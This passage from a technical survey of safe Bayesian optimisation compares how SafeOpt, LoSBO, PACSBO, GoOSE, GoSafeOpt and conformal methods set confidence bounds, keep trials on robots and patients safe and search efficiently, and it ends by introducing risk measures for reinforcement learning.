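Here $B$ is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function, and $\delta$ is the failure probability that the user accepts for the whole run. The noise variance $s^2$ and the matrix $K_t$ are those of the Gaussian process fit. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$.

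The norm has a simple form for a function built from weighted copies of the kernel. If $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, then

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)}$$

With a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Functions that vary quickly relative to the kernel have larger norms.

The term $B$ covers the error that would remain even with perfect measurements. Before any trial, the prediction is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 everywhere. A function with norm $B$ never exceeds $B$ in absolute value, so bounds of $B$ standard deviations either side of the prediction contain it. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) notes that β = $B$ remains sufficient after any number of noise-free trials. The square-root term covers the measurement noise.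 It depends on which settings the user has tested but not on their scores, and it grows faster when the trials are spread out.

Suppose $B = 10$, $R = s = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. After 20 trials at one setting, the determinant is 2,001 and β is 14.1. If the 20 trials are instead at settings so far apart that they are uncorrelated under the kernel, β is 20.1. Published implementations have set β to 2, 3 or 4. When $R = s$, the formula never gives a β below 3.0 at this $\delta$, even if $B = 0$.

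### Testing the shortcut

SafeOpt's safety guarantee requires confidence bounds that hold for all settings and all rounds together. The usual choice of β = 2 places the bounds two standard deviations from the mean, which covers about 95% of a normal distribution. That figure applies only to one setting in one round, and only if the Gaussian process is a correct model of the function.

Fiedler and colleagues first checked the bounds without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random one-dimensional functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, with 100 points per set. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel. With β = 2, the true function went outside the bounds at one or more points in 27% of the data sets on average, and the rate varied greatly between functions. The data covered only a quarter of the range they checked, so many of these errors may lie far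 from any data point, where SafeOpt would not sample soon.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The safety threshold was slightly below each function's average, and the Lipschitz constant was 10% above the steepest slope. They ran the version that computes β from the formula, which they call Real-β-SafeOpt, with $\delta = 0.01$. The last column gives the predicted best setting's score as a share of the distance from the threshold to the optimum.

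| How β was set | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Formula, true norm (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With β = 2, SafeOpt made unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. The average over all functions was much lower, but an engineer with one machine faces one function and can't tell whether it resembles the average or the worst. The theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately, so a low average doesn't satisfy it.

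With the true norm, Real-β-SafeOpt made no unsafe trial in a million runs. A failure probability of 1% would have allowed up to 10,000 failures, so the bounds were wider than necessary, and as a result almost a third of the runs never started. With a norm of 2.5, the safety guarantee did not hold, since 1,338 runs failed on the worst function where the guarantee would have allowed 100. Overestimating the norm is not a good solution either, because using twice the true norm prevented two thirds of the runs from starting.

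### Why engineers can't derive the norm

An engineer may know the largest possible motor current, or how much the tracking error changes when a gain changes by 10%, but no known method converts such facts into a value for $B$. Fiedler and colleagues review the mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that helps to do this. One describes the norm as a kind of energy that penalises high frequencies, which gives intuition but no value. Others require the function's exact values at many points, which are unavailable before the experiment, and even then they generally give only lower bounds.

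Data from the run have the same weakness. The norm of the Gaussian process's own prediction approaches the true norm from below as the data accumulate, so using it as $B$ would make the confidence bounds too narrow. The engineer also cannot tune $B$ by trial and error, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

Unsafe settings can also dominate the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a factor $a$ at every step. With $a = 0.9999$ the system settles at the target, but with $a = 1.0001$ its distance from the target grows exponentially. A tiny change in $a$ therefore produces a huge change in the score and a large norm. A correct value of $B$ has to account for this change even if the learner never tries settings near it, which makes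 the bounds unnecessarily wide in the safe region.

The norm is also defined only relative to the kernel. If the kernel assumes a smoother function than the real one, the real function may not have a finite norm, in which case no value of $B$ is valid. The most important kernel setting is usually the length scale, the distance over which scores stay similar. When Fiedler and colleagues set it four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt made unsafe trials in roughly a tenth of the runs. (Their two figures, 12.57% of all runs and 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, contradict each other.) A length scale five times too short mainly slowed the search. Using the wrong kernel family with the correct length scale barely affected performance.

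### A Lipschitz constant and bounded noise

Fiedler and colleagues propose to remove the Gaussian process from the safety check. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), adds settings to the certified safe set by a rule that uses only the latest measurement $y_{t-1}$, the Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound $E$ on the size of the noise:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \big\{x \in D : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1}, x) \ge h\big\}$$

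The true score at the tested setting is at least $y_{t-1} - E$, and it can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is therefore safe with certainty, not just with high probability. For example, with a threshold of 0, a measured score of 0.9, $E = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, LoSBO certifies every setting within a distance of 0.4.

The Gaussian process still determines which certified setting to test, so a bad kernel or a small β can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one. Users can adjust β freely, even during the run. In the same experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 ran no unsafe trials, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than every version in the table.

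Fiedler and colleagues set $E$ to twice the largest possible noise. With a smaller value, a safe setting just above the threshold could produce a measurement below it, and an operator might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

These results depend on a correct Lipschitz constant, which Fiedler and colleagues computed from the test functions themselves. Given that constant, the proof already rules out unsafe trials, so the experiments mainly show that the search remains efficient, not that an engineer could find the constant. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Tokmak and colleagues reply that both the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound are usually unknown, and that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. A sharp drop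 at the edge of stability makes the Lipschitz constant large too. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so strictly speaking no finite $E$ is valid for it.

Still, asking for a Lipschitz constant seems better than asking for an RKHS norm. Engineers can discuss and disagree about how fast a motor's temperature rises as a gain increases, but nobody has comparable intuitions about an RKHS norm. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it finds the reachable optimum.

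### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, keep the norm but estimate it during the run. Their algorithm simulates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, averages their norms, and adds a margin for sampling error. In an example with a true norm of 1, the bound fell from 5.71 with five measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The bound is therefore loosest at the start, when the algorithm has to decide whether it can leave the seed set.

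This bound is valid if the simulated functions have, on average, at least the norm of the real one. The user influences that average by choosing the range of the random weights. Tokmak and colleagues say the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and the range is too narrow. In their test with too narrow a range, PACSBO still made no unsafe trials, whereas SafeOpt made some when its norm was set five times too low. But PACSBO also contains a neural network that predicts norms, and when the range is too narrow, safety may depend on that prediction, which has no guarantee.

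The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with a high quantile. It simulates 1,000 functions, discards some of those with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm. At the paper's settings, it can discard nearly 80. By the theorem, with 99% confidence in the simulation step, the whole run is then safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. Stricter settings can raise this probability but widen the bounds. The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested points, so that a steep change elsewhere doesn't widen the bounds in those regions.

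On a test function with a norm of 5, this method found the optimum without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt missed the optimum with the norm set to 25 and made unsafe trials with it set to 1. The method also improved the controllers in six simulated control tasks without an unsafe trial. These comparisons show only that estimating the norm is better than guessing it badly.

The theorem assumes that the real function's norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). Tokmak and colleagues concede that the real function is fixed, and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about which functions occur in nature. They tested the estimate on 200 functions and found it too low for only two, where the guarantee allows about 20. But they built the test functions in much the same way as the simulated ones, by adding randomly placed copies of the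 same kernel with random weights, so the test nearly satisfies the assumption by design.

The estimate can fail when two functions agree at every tested setting but one drops suddenly between those settings. Both produce the same measurements, so the algorithm cannot tell them apart, although the function with the drop may have a far larger norm. An estimate that is valid for both must come from simulated functions that contain such drops often enough. The quadrotor crash described earlier came from such a drop, and adding up smooth bumps rarely produces one. The data narrow down the norm only after the user has decided which functions are plausible.

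### Simulating the noise or the whole function

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces the assumption about the noise with a simulator that the user supplies. In each round, the algorithm draws many noise values from the simulator and takes the largest as its noise bound. For a single function and the configuration used in the paper's experiments, 71 draws are enough in the first round and 171 in round 200. The noise may have heavy tails or vary between settings, but the method still needs the RKHS norm.

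In its test with heavy-tailed noise, the method stayed safe while a standard version made unsafe trials. But the standard version assumed a noise level of $R = 0.00001$, while the noise had a standard deviation of up to about 0.2, so the comparison shows the effect of a badly wrong noise level at least as much as the effect of heavy tails. The method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation, with the norm assumed to be 1.

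*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* requires neither the norm nor β. The user chooses a set of basic shapes and a distribution for their weights, and the algorithm simulates whole functions that fit the data. At each setting, the lowest and highest simulated values become the confidence bounds. An engineer who suspects a sudden drop can include shapes with jumps, which are difficult to model with an ordinary kernel.

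The number of simulated functions required grows with the number of settings. For 1,000 settings, one reward function and one safety function, the basic theorem requires more than 40,000 simulated functions per round at a failure probability of 10%, although a refined version may give tighter bounds. The theorem covers one round at a time, so a guarantee for a whole run requires a lower failure probability in each round.

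This method needs a stronger form of the i.i.d. assumption, in which the entire real function follows the same distribution as the simulated ones after the data have come in. The paper acknowledges that its way of fitting simulated functions to the data generally doesn't produce the distribution given by Bayes' rule. The bounds could therefore be too narrow even if an engineer chose exactly the right shapes and weights beforehand. The method tuned a real pendulum without a violation, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often the assumption holds.

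### Allowing a fixed rate of failures

Zhang and colleagues make no assumption about the safety function, but the user must accept that some fraction α of the trials may be unsafe. Their algorithm adjusts β using online conformal prediction, which corrects a model's error bars according to how often they have recently been wrong. It keeps a running tally that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one, and β increases with the tally. Once the tally reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the algorithm tests only the seed set until the tally falls below 1.

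One of their experiments has 50 trials, α = 0.3 and an update rate of 2. If the tally starts at zero, an unsafe first trial raises it to about 1.45, so the next trial has to use a seed. That safe trial lowers the tally to 0.9, which gives β = 1.6, and another safe trial lowers β to 0.45. After a third safe trial, β is zero, and the algorithm will test any setting whose predicted safety value is at least zero. The method provides a formal guarantee for a failure budget like the one described earlier, but it limits failures by reacting to them, so it is unsuitable where even one failure, such as a seizure, is unacceptable.

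With 20 trials and α = 0.1, the conformal method kept the failure rate below 10% even when the kernel's length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt exceeded 10% when the kernel was wrong or the assumed norm was too small. With the correct kernel and a valid norm, SafeOpt had no failures and reached about 83% of the optimum, compared with 84.5% for the conformal method. An engineer who knew the norm would therefore gain little from allowing failures.

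The guarantee depends on knowing whether each trial was unsafe. When measurements are noisy, the algorithm also counts a pass as a failure if it falls within a set margin of the safety threshold. For normally distributed noise, 25 trials and 90% reliability, this margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. Zhang and colleagues give a version that estimates the noise distribution from samples, but at these settings their formula would require about 130,000 noise samples for 99% confidence in the estimated tail.

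Sometimes the safety limit is itself an estimate, as in the blood-pressure trial of Avery and colleagues, so nobody can see whether an experiment was unsafe. The allowed violation rate must then cover both errors in the estimated limit and cases where the treatment falls below it. If the user accepts violations for 1% of patients and the estimated limit is too low for 0.4%, the new treatment can fall below the estimated limit for at most 0.6%. Adding more patients to the trial won't reveal whether the 0.4% figure was wrong.

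### What the record on hardware supports

Fixed values of β have worked in some experiments. Berkenkamp and colleagues flew their first quadrotor test with β = 2 and had no unsafe flight, and others have reported successes with 3 and 4. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed β can be a useful heuristic. It may also be safer than it looks, because multiplying the kernel by four doubles the prior standard deviation and halves the norm. A user who starts with a large prior uncertainty therefore gets wide bounds even with β = 2.

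A few successful runs are weak evidence about the failure rate. If 28.6% of runs contained an unsafe trial, as on the worst test function, there would still be a 36% chance that three runs in a row were all safe. Many safe flights within one run add little evidence, because they share one function and one set of model errors. Fiedler and colleagues describe using a fixed β as a form of cautious optimisation. It avoids settings that the model predicts are risky, which may be all the engineer needs for a robot that can survive a fall. But it doesn't justify a statement such as "unsafe with probability at most 1%", and researchers who run SafeOpt with β = 2 can't claim the guarantee of SafeOpt's theorem for their experiments.

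### Which assumptions can safe trials check?

An engineer can partly check some of the assumptions. Repeating a seed setting many times makes it possible to measure the noise there, although the noise may be larger elsewhere. If measurements at two safe settings differ by more than $2E$ plus $L$ times the distance between the settings, then $L$ or $E$ is too small. If only a function with a norm above $B$ could have produced a set of precise measurements, then $B$ is too small.

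These checks can refute an assumption but cannot confirm it for untried settings. Estimating the Lipschitz constant from trials is circular, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, because those trials already have to be safe. Justifying the i.i.d. assumption would require a collection of similar machines whose safe and unsafe behaviour somebody has already mapped. The remaining evidence has to come from physics or a simulator, and how often a constant taken from a simulator holds on the real machine is an open question.

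## Searching faster within and beyond the known safe region

SafeOpt tests possible expanders on every side of the certified safe set, including sides where no good setting can lie. In the worked example, it tested the setting 0.45 because a good result there would certify 0.60. Suppose the model already shows that 0.60 and 0.75 can score at most 0.85. The seed is known to score at least 0.90, so certifying 0.60 can't improve the final answer, and the trial is wasted. The problem gets worse with more parameters because a larger share of the safe set lies on its border. If the safe set is a block with ten settings along each side, that share is 36% with two parameters and 67% with five.

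Several newer methods try only settings certified as safe, as SafeOpt does, but choose among them differently. This speeds up the search without making it safer, because safety still depends on valid confidence bounds.

### Expanding first, or only on request

StageOpt splits the run into two stages. In the first, it tests only possible expanders, always choosing the one with the widest interval for any safety function. This stage ends when all those intervals are narrower than the chosen accuracy, or after a fixed number of trials. In the second stage, an ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB searches the certified safe set. StageOpt therefore does not have to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about the score, which may be in different units. The stages can also use different measurements. In a clinical trial, for example, researchers could ask the patient only about comfort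 during the first stage.

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25×25 grid, using 30 sets of functions, ten seeds for each and 100 trials per run. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast and generally found good settings sooner, although the two methods performed similarly in a simple case with one safety function. The safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the score, which suits a method that handles them separately. Sui and colleagues also tested an ordinary constrained optimiser that checks the risk of each trial separately. To match the other methods' 10% failure probability over the whole run, it had to limit the risk to 0.1% per trial, which made it too cautious to find the optimum.

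StageOpt still maps the whole reachable region before it optimises, and in these tests the first stage could take up to 80 of the 100 trials. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, show a case where it keeps testing settings near the safety limit although the best setting is already known to be safe. Their algorithm, GoOSE, expands the safe set only when an ordinary optimiser proposes a setting outside it:

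1. The optimiser proposes a setting from the optimistic safe set, which contains every setting that further safe trials might still certify.
2. If the proposal is already certified, GoOSE tests it.
3. If not, GoOSE looks for uncertified settings that lie on a short path to the proposal and that one more safe trial might certify. It then tests the most uncertain certified setting that could do this.
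4. GoOSE repeats the third step until it has certified the proposal or shown that it can't be certified at the chosen accuracy. In the latter case, the optimiser proposes something else.

In the worked example, GP-UCB would propose 0.15, which has the highest upper bound (1.10), and GoOSE would test it immediately. If the upper bound at 0.60 were 1.20 instead of 0.85, GP-UCB would propose 0.60, and GoOSE would test 0.45, as SafeOpt does.

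Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE is safe under the usual assumptions and that, in the worst case, it needs about as many safety measurements as a method that explores everything. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's and StageOpt's on random functions of one and two parameters, and the advantage was larger with two parameters.

GoOSE also works when the learner has to travel between settings, as a robot does on a map. In 800 simulated grid worlds, it found a first safe path to the goal with about 40% as many measurements as an earlier algorithm that explores the whole safe area. Turchetta and colleagues then simulated a rover on 16 terrain maps of Mars, with slopes above 25° counted as unsafe. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as the earlier algorithm, and a competing goal-directed method needed 38%. The competing method reduced the rover's travel to 0.7% of the earlier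 algorithm's, against 12.7% for GoOSE. However, it took about 14 times as much computing time per step as GoOSE and isn't guaranteed to find a path if one exists. An engineer who wants to limit distance rather than measurements might prefer it, or could change GoOSE's ranking to favour nearby places.

### Choosing the most informative trial

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE all test the most uncertain setting in some group. But high uncertainty about one setting doesn't mean that a test there would settle whether another is safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measure this directly. For any setting $z$, the model gives a probability that $z$ is unsafe, and the entropy $H_n(z)$ measures how undecided the model is. The entropy is 1 bit when the probability is one half. If the prediction is three standard deviations above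 the safety threshold, the entropy is only about 0.015 bits. The method chooses

$$x_{n+1} = \arg\max_{x \in S_n}\; \max_{z}\; \Big( H_n(z) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H_{n+1}(z \mid x, y)\big] \Big)$$

where $S_n$ is the certified safe set and $y$ is the possible result of a test at $x$. The expression in brackets is the average drop in entropy at $z$. The drop is small if the model is already sure about $z$, or if a test at $x$ would reveal little about it.

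This criterion needs no Lipschitz constant. Bottero and colleagues ran their method and StageOpt for 100 trials on each of 100 random functions of two parameters. Their method certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried. A version of StageOpt that finds expanders from the Gaussian process alone did about as well as their method, so much of the benefit seems to come from dropping the constant. StageOpt can slow down if the constant is too low, because almost every setting then looks like a possible expander, or if it is too high, because there may be no possible expanders left. All the methods used β = 2, so no safety guarantee covered a whole run.

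The 2022 method only explores. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) adds a second quantity, the amount a test would reveal about the highest score within the safe set. Each trial tests the setting with the largest value of either quantity. On its own, the second quantity can leave the search stuck. In one of the paper's examples, the best score in the initial safe set lies near its left edge, but the true safe optimum lies beyond the right edge, and maximising the second quantity alone does not lead the search there. The combined method alternates between expanding the safe set and optimising within it until it identifies the reachable optimum. The 2022 proof showed only that uncertainty inside the safe set vanishes once the set stops growing. The full version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues,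 2026), shows that the method can learn the value of the reachable optimum to any chosen precision.

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, combine both purposes in one criterion. "Transductive" here means learning about particular targets instead of the whole function. The targets are all settings, certified or not, that might be safe and might be the best. The learner tests the certified setting that would leave the least total variance over those targets. In a Gaussian process, a test at $x$ lowers the variance at a target $x'$ by

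$$\frac{k_n(x,x')^2}{\sigma_n^2(x) + s^2}$$

where $k_n(x,x')$ is the model's current covariance between the two settings and $s^2$ is the noise variance. A trial is therefore valuable if its result is closely related to the scores of many targets. Settings that cannot be the best are not targets, so the learner tests them only for what they reveal about settings that might be.

Hübotter and colleagues also show that some uncertainty about an uncertified setting would usually remain even if the learner knew the function perfectly throughout the safe set. The kernel determines how much uncertainty remains, so a kernel that lets scores change quickly also limits how far the search can ever extend.

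They compared two versions of their method with SafeOpt and the 2022 method of Bottero and colleagues on functions of one and two parameters and on tuning a quadcopter's controller. Both versions matched or beat the best competitor in all three tasks. SafeOpt lost time by expanding the safe region in directions already known to be poor, while the method of Bottero and colleagues did worse in the two-parameter task because it only expanded the region. The 2024 method of Bottero and colleagues removes that weakness, so this comparison doesn't settle which approach is faster.

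### Uneven noise

The variance formula also shows why noise matters when it differs between settings. With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 at $x$, a test with noise variance 0.01 lowers the variance at the target by about 0.25. With noise variance 1, the reduction is only 0.125, so the learner would need more trials to gain the same information. Methods that choose tests using only the model's uncertainty keep returning to noisy settings because the intervals there stay wide.

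Bottero and colleagues tested this in nine and ten dimensions on a symmetric function with two equally good optima, one in a low-noise half of the domain and one in a high-noise half. Across 70 runs in each case, their method found better safe settings than the StageOpt variants, which stayed nearer the starting point. It used the noise levels to choose its trials, so this advantage depends on knowing them.

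Choosing trials this way makes learning faster but doesn't favour settings with steady results. A risk-averse search can do that by changing the objective to

$$f(x) - \alpha\, s^2(x)$$

where $s^2(x)$ is the variance of the results at setting $x$ and $\alpha$ sets how much the user dislikes variation. With $\alpha = 1$, a controller with an average score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 is worth 0.64. One with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is worth 0.79, so the risk-averse search prefers it. The learner has to repeat trials to estimate the variance, and should subtract any part that comes only from the sensor. Changing the objective doesn't change the safety check, which may still cover only the average result.

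### Reaching a separate safe region

Every method so far stays within the region it can reach through certified settings. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) can cross an unsafe gap because it monitors each run and can interrupt it. It alternates between local and global search.

The local search works like SafeOpt, but also records every state the system passes through. For the cart, a state would include the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A controller that has kept the cart safe from a given state onward can do so again, however the cart reached that state. Each safe run therefore provides a backup controller for many states without extra runs.

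Once the local search has finished, the global search tries the most uncertain controller outside the certified safe set. At each measurement of the state $x$, GoSafeOpt looks for a stored controller $a_s$ and a state $x_s$ that it safely passed through, such that

$$\ell_n(a_s) \ge L_x\big(\lVert x - x_s\rVert + \Xi\big)$$

Here $\ell_n(a_s)$ is the lower bound on the stored controller's safety margin, $L_x$ is the fastest rate at which that margin can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the farthest the state can move between two measurements. If no stored pair passes the check, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup controller with the largest remaining margin. Because the check includes $\Xi$, at least one backup is still safe when it first fails. For example, with a lower bound of 0.4, $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 0.05$, the new controller may take the system up to 0.15 away from a recorded state.

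If the run finishes uninterrupted, GoSafeOpt adds the new controller to the safe set and starts a local search around it. If the backup takes over, GoSafeOpt sets that controller aside but may try it again once later runs have added more backups.

The safety guarantee requires more assumptions than SafeOpt's. The current state and controller must determine what happens next, the sensors must measure the full state, and the user must know $L_x$ and $\Xi$. Sukhija and colleagues give a version for noisy state measurements, which switches earlier. The safety limit must also apply at every moment, like a minimum distance to a wall. It can't apply to a total over the run, because the amounts accumulated before and after the switch could each be within the limit but together exceed it. These conditions fit a robot with fast sensors much better than a patient, whose state doctors can only partly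 observe.

Sukhija and colleagues first tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm in 20 runs of 200 trials. A grid search had shown that the safe settings form separate regions. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller, but GoSafeOpt came within 0.007 of the best score in the grid search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, and the failures occurred during local search, where it relies on the same confidence bounds as SafeOpt. In a task with four parameters, GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials in 20 runs. An ordinary constrained optimiser performed similarly but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

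Sukhija and colleagues then tuned three controller parameters on a real robot arm that had to follow a path near a wall. In three runs of 50 trials, the arm never hit the wall, and at least once a backup controller steered it away. GoSafeOpt found a controller that followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's. Two of its three parameters ended at the upper limit of the search range, so an even better controller may lie outside that range. The runs also depended on a simulator, which they used to choose plausible ranges for the kernel parameters, β and the switching distances.

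GoSafeOpt finds the global optimum only if some global trial lands in the region containing it and finishes without interruption. If every trial in that region would pass through states far from all recorded ones, the backup will always take over before the trial finishes.

### Many parameters

SafeOpt compares settings from a finite list. With 100 values per parameter, the list has 10,000 entries for two parameters and ten billion for five. A coarser grid has fewer entries, but neighbouring settings may then be too far apart for SafeOpt to certify new ones as safe. According to Bottero and colleagues, methods of this kind are difficult to apply with more than three parameters.

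One alternative is to search the continuous space directly. Bottero and colleagues did this for a safety function of five parameters, and the certified safe set kept growing. Their criterion must be optimised over the tested setting and the target together, so five parameters produce a ten-dimensional problem before every trial. An optimiser may miss the best solution, which can waste a trial but doesn't make it unsafe, because the tested setting must still pass the safety check. SafeOptSwarm, a variant that Sukhija and colleagues used as a comparison, instead adapts its list of candidate settings during the search, but it isn't guaranteed to explore everything reachable.

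For problems with nine and ten parameters, Bottero and colleagues borrowed an idea from the LineBO algorithm. Before each trial, they drew a random line through the space and chose the most informative safe setting on that line. Each choice therefore takes little computation, but few random lines point towards the optimum. In ten dimensions, a step of length 1 along a random line typically moves only about 0.3 in any given direction. Since the safety margin limits the length of each step, the search may need many more steps than one directed towards the optimum. It can also miss improvements that require a particular combination of changes until it draws a suitable line.

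GoSafeOpt can handle more state variables than its predecessor, which explored states on a grid and was therefore limited to about three. GoSafeOpt removes that limit by recording states passively, and the simulated arm had six or seven state variables. But it still searches over controllers much like SafeOpt, and Sukhija and colleagues leave controllers with very many parameters to other methods.

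### What the search costs along the way

Most of these theorems concern only the final recommendation. A low-regret guarantee is stronger because it requires the average loss per trial to fall to zero.

If its optimiser has a regret guarantee, GoOSE preserves that guarantee, apart from a limited number of extra safety measurements. But the limit on these measurements grows with the number of reachable settings, so it becomes useless on a very fine grid. Regret is also measured only against the best reachable setting.

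Losalka and Scarlett assume more about safety and obtain a stronger result, with regret measured against the global safe optimum. In their drug example, $s$ is the dose of one drug and $x$ describes the doses of the others. They assume that toxicity $g(s,x)$, which must stay below a limit $h$, rises with $s$, and that $s = 0$ is safe for every $x$. The safe doses for each $x$ therefore form one unbroken range starting at zero, so no safe region is cut off from the seeds. The benefit of the drug can rise or fall with the dose.

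The M-SafeOpt algorithm drops a combination $x$ when no safe dose of it could be the best. Suppose the highest certified dose of $x$ is 0.3, toxicity there is at least 0.7, the limit is 1, and toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of dose. No dose above 0.3 + (1 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.9 can be safe. If the benefit at 0.3 is at most 0.4 and can rise by at most 0.5 per unit, it can't exceed 0.7 at any safe dose above 0.3. M-SafeOpt therefore drops $x$ if another combination is known to have a benefit of at least 0.75 and no certified dose of $x$ could match that. It then tests the most uncertain of the remaining options, counting uncertainty about toxicity only at the highest certified doses where expansion might still lead to a better result.

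Losalka and Scarlett prove that the average regret per trial falls to zero. A variant looks for the best dose for every $x$, which is useful when $x$ describes patient characteristics such as age. Besides assuming monotonicity, the method requires the user to know a minimum rate at which toxicity rises, and this rate must hold at every dose. A drug that causes no measurable toxicity until a threshold dose would violate this assumption. Losalka and Scarlett argue that limits of this kind can't be avoided in general. They tested the algorithm only on artificial functions, where it clearly outperformed several simpler methods.

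### Results on patients and machines

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt clinically in one patient with tetraplegia, who made 564 gripping attempts over ten weeks. They used a version that learns from comparisons between stimulation patterns instead of numerical scores. It chose patterns for a 32-channel electrode array on the spinal cord, and for each pattern the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes.

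StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns, and the physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns clearly outperformed the physician's best choice. But that choice was a fixed benchmark, and ten weeks of stimulation and practice may have improved the patient's grip. The model assumes that the patient's response does not change over time, so it can't separate the effects of recovery and better stimulation. The safety record is encouraging, but a comparison with physicians would need more patients and tests of both sets of patterns in the same weeks.

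Most of the evidence from physical machines comes from tuning controllers with a few parameters, as in the quadrotor and robot-arm experiments. Stenger and colleagues also list a study that used a Lipschitz-based safe search to tune a car's steering controller. They note that many studies of safe optimisation fix the kernel's parameters before the first trial. Part of those studies' success therefore comes from engineers already knowing roughly how the system behaved.

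*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (February 2026), which considers mobile networks, warns that a badly chosen seed set and a cautious exploration parameter can together keep the search inside its initial region. Sharing results between similar systems could help, because trials on one system could indicate where to expand the search on another. This would be safe only if the model correctly represented how much the systems differ. A setting that works at one site may fail at another with different traffic, and pooled data could hide that difference.

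### Open problems

No safe search method yet both handles dozens of parameters and is guaranteed to find the reachable optimum in a realistic number of trials. Random lines and adaptive lists make the computation manageable, but they don't reduce how much the learner has to find out about safety. Progress probably requires knowledge of the system's structure, for example that only a few combinations of parameters affect safety.

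Systems that change over time threaten safety more directly. SafeOpt never removes a setting from the certified safe set, but motors wear out and patients recover, so even settings in the seed set could become unsafe. Sui and colleagues list changing conditions as future work. One approach would be to include time in the kernel, so that old results gradually lose weight and old certificates expire. The learner would then have to use some trials to renew certificates, and if the system changed quickly enough, no trials would be left for improvement.

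Nobody can yet say in general how many extra trials safety requires, but a simple case gives a minimum. Suppose the score is 0.4 above the threshold everywhere between the seed and the optimum, the Lipschitz constant is 2, and the optimum is 1 unit away. Each certification can then extend the safe region by at most 0.2, so a learner that relies only on the Lipschitz constant must test at least five settings before it can try the optimum. Noisy measurements require repeated trials at each of them. SafeOpt's theorem allows many trials for every reachable setting. The number needed lies between these figures and may often be modest, since GoSafeOpt matched the ordinary constrained optimiser in the four-parameter task while avoiding that optimiser's unsafe trials.

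## Choosing a risk measure and computing a risk-averse policy

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes the learner's objective rather than restricting which trials it may run, as safe Bayesian optimisation does. The designer picks a risk measure, which reduces the distribution of possible returns to one number, and an algorithm searches for the policy that optimises it. Let the return $R$ be the total reward of an episode minus any costs, so that higher is better.

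### What each measure leaves out

The simplest measure is the variance penalty from the earlier discussion of uneven noise, now applied to the return:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - c\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

A variance penalty applies to returns above the mean as well as those below it. Suppose one policy always returns 1, while a second returns 1 or 11 with equal probability. The second policy never returns less than the first, but its mean is 6 and its variance is 25, so with $c = 0.25$ it scores $6 - 0.25 \times 25 = -0.25$, while the first scores 1.

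Entropic risk, which comes from an exponential utility function, avoids this fault:

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta R}\big]$$

Low returns dominate the average because the exponential magnifies them, and a better outcome always raises the score. Choosing $\eta$ is difficult. In the earlier cart example, Policy A scores −1 at every $\eta$, while Policy B scores −0.82 at $\eta = 0.1$ and −1.39 at $\eta = 0.2$. The ranking changes at about 0.14, and an engineer could rarely work out from a safety requirement which side of 0.14 to choose. The right value also depends on the units of reward.

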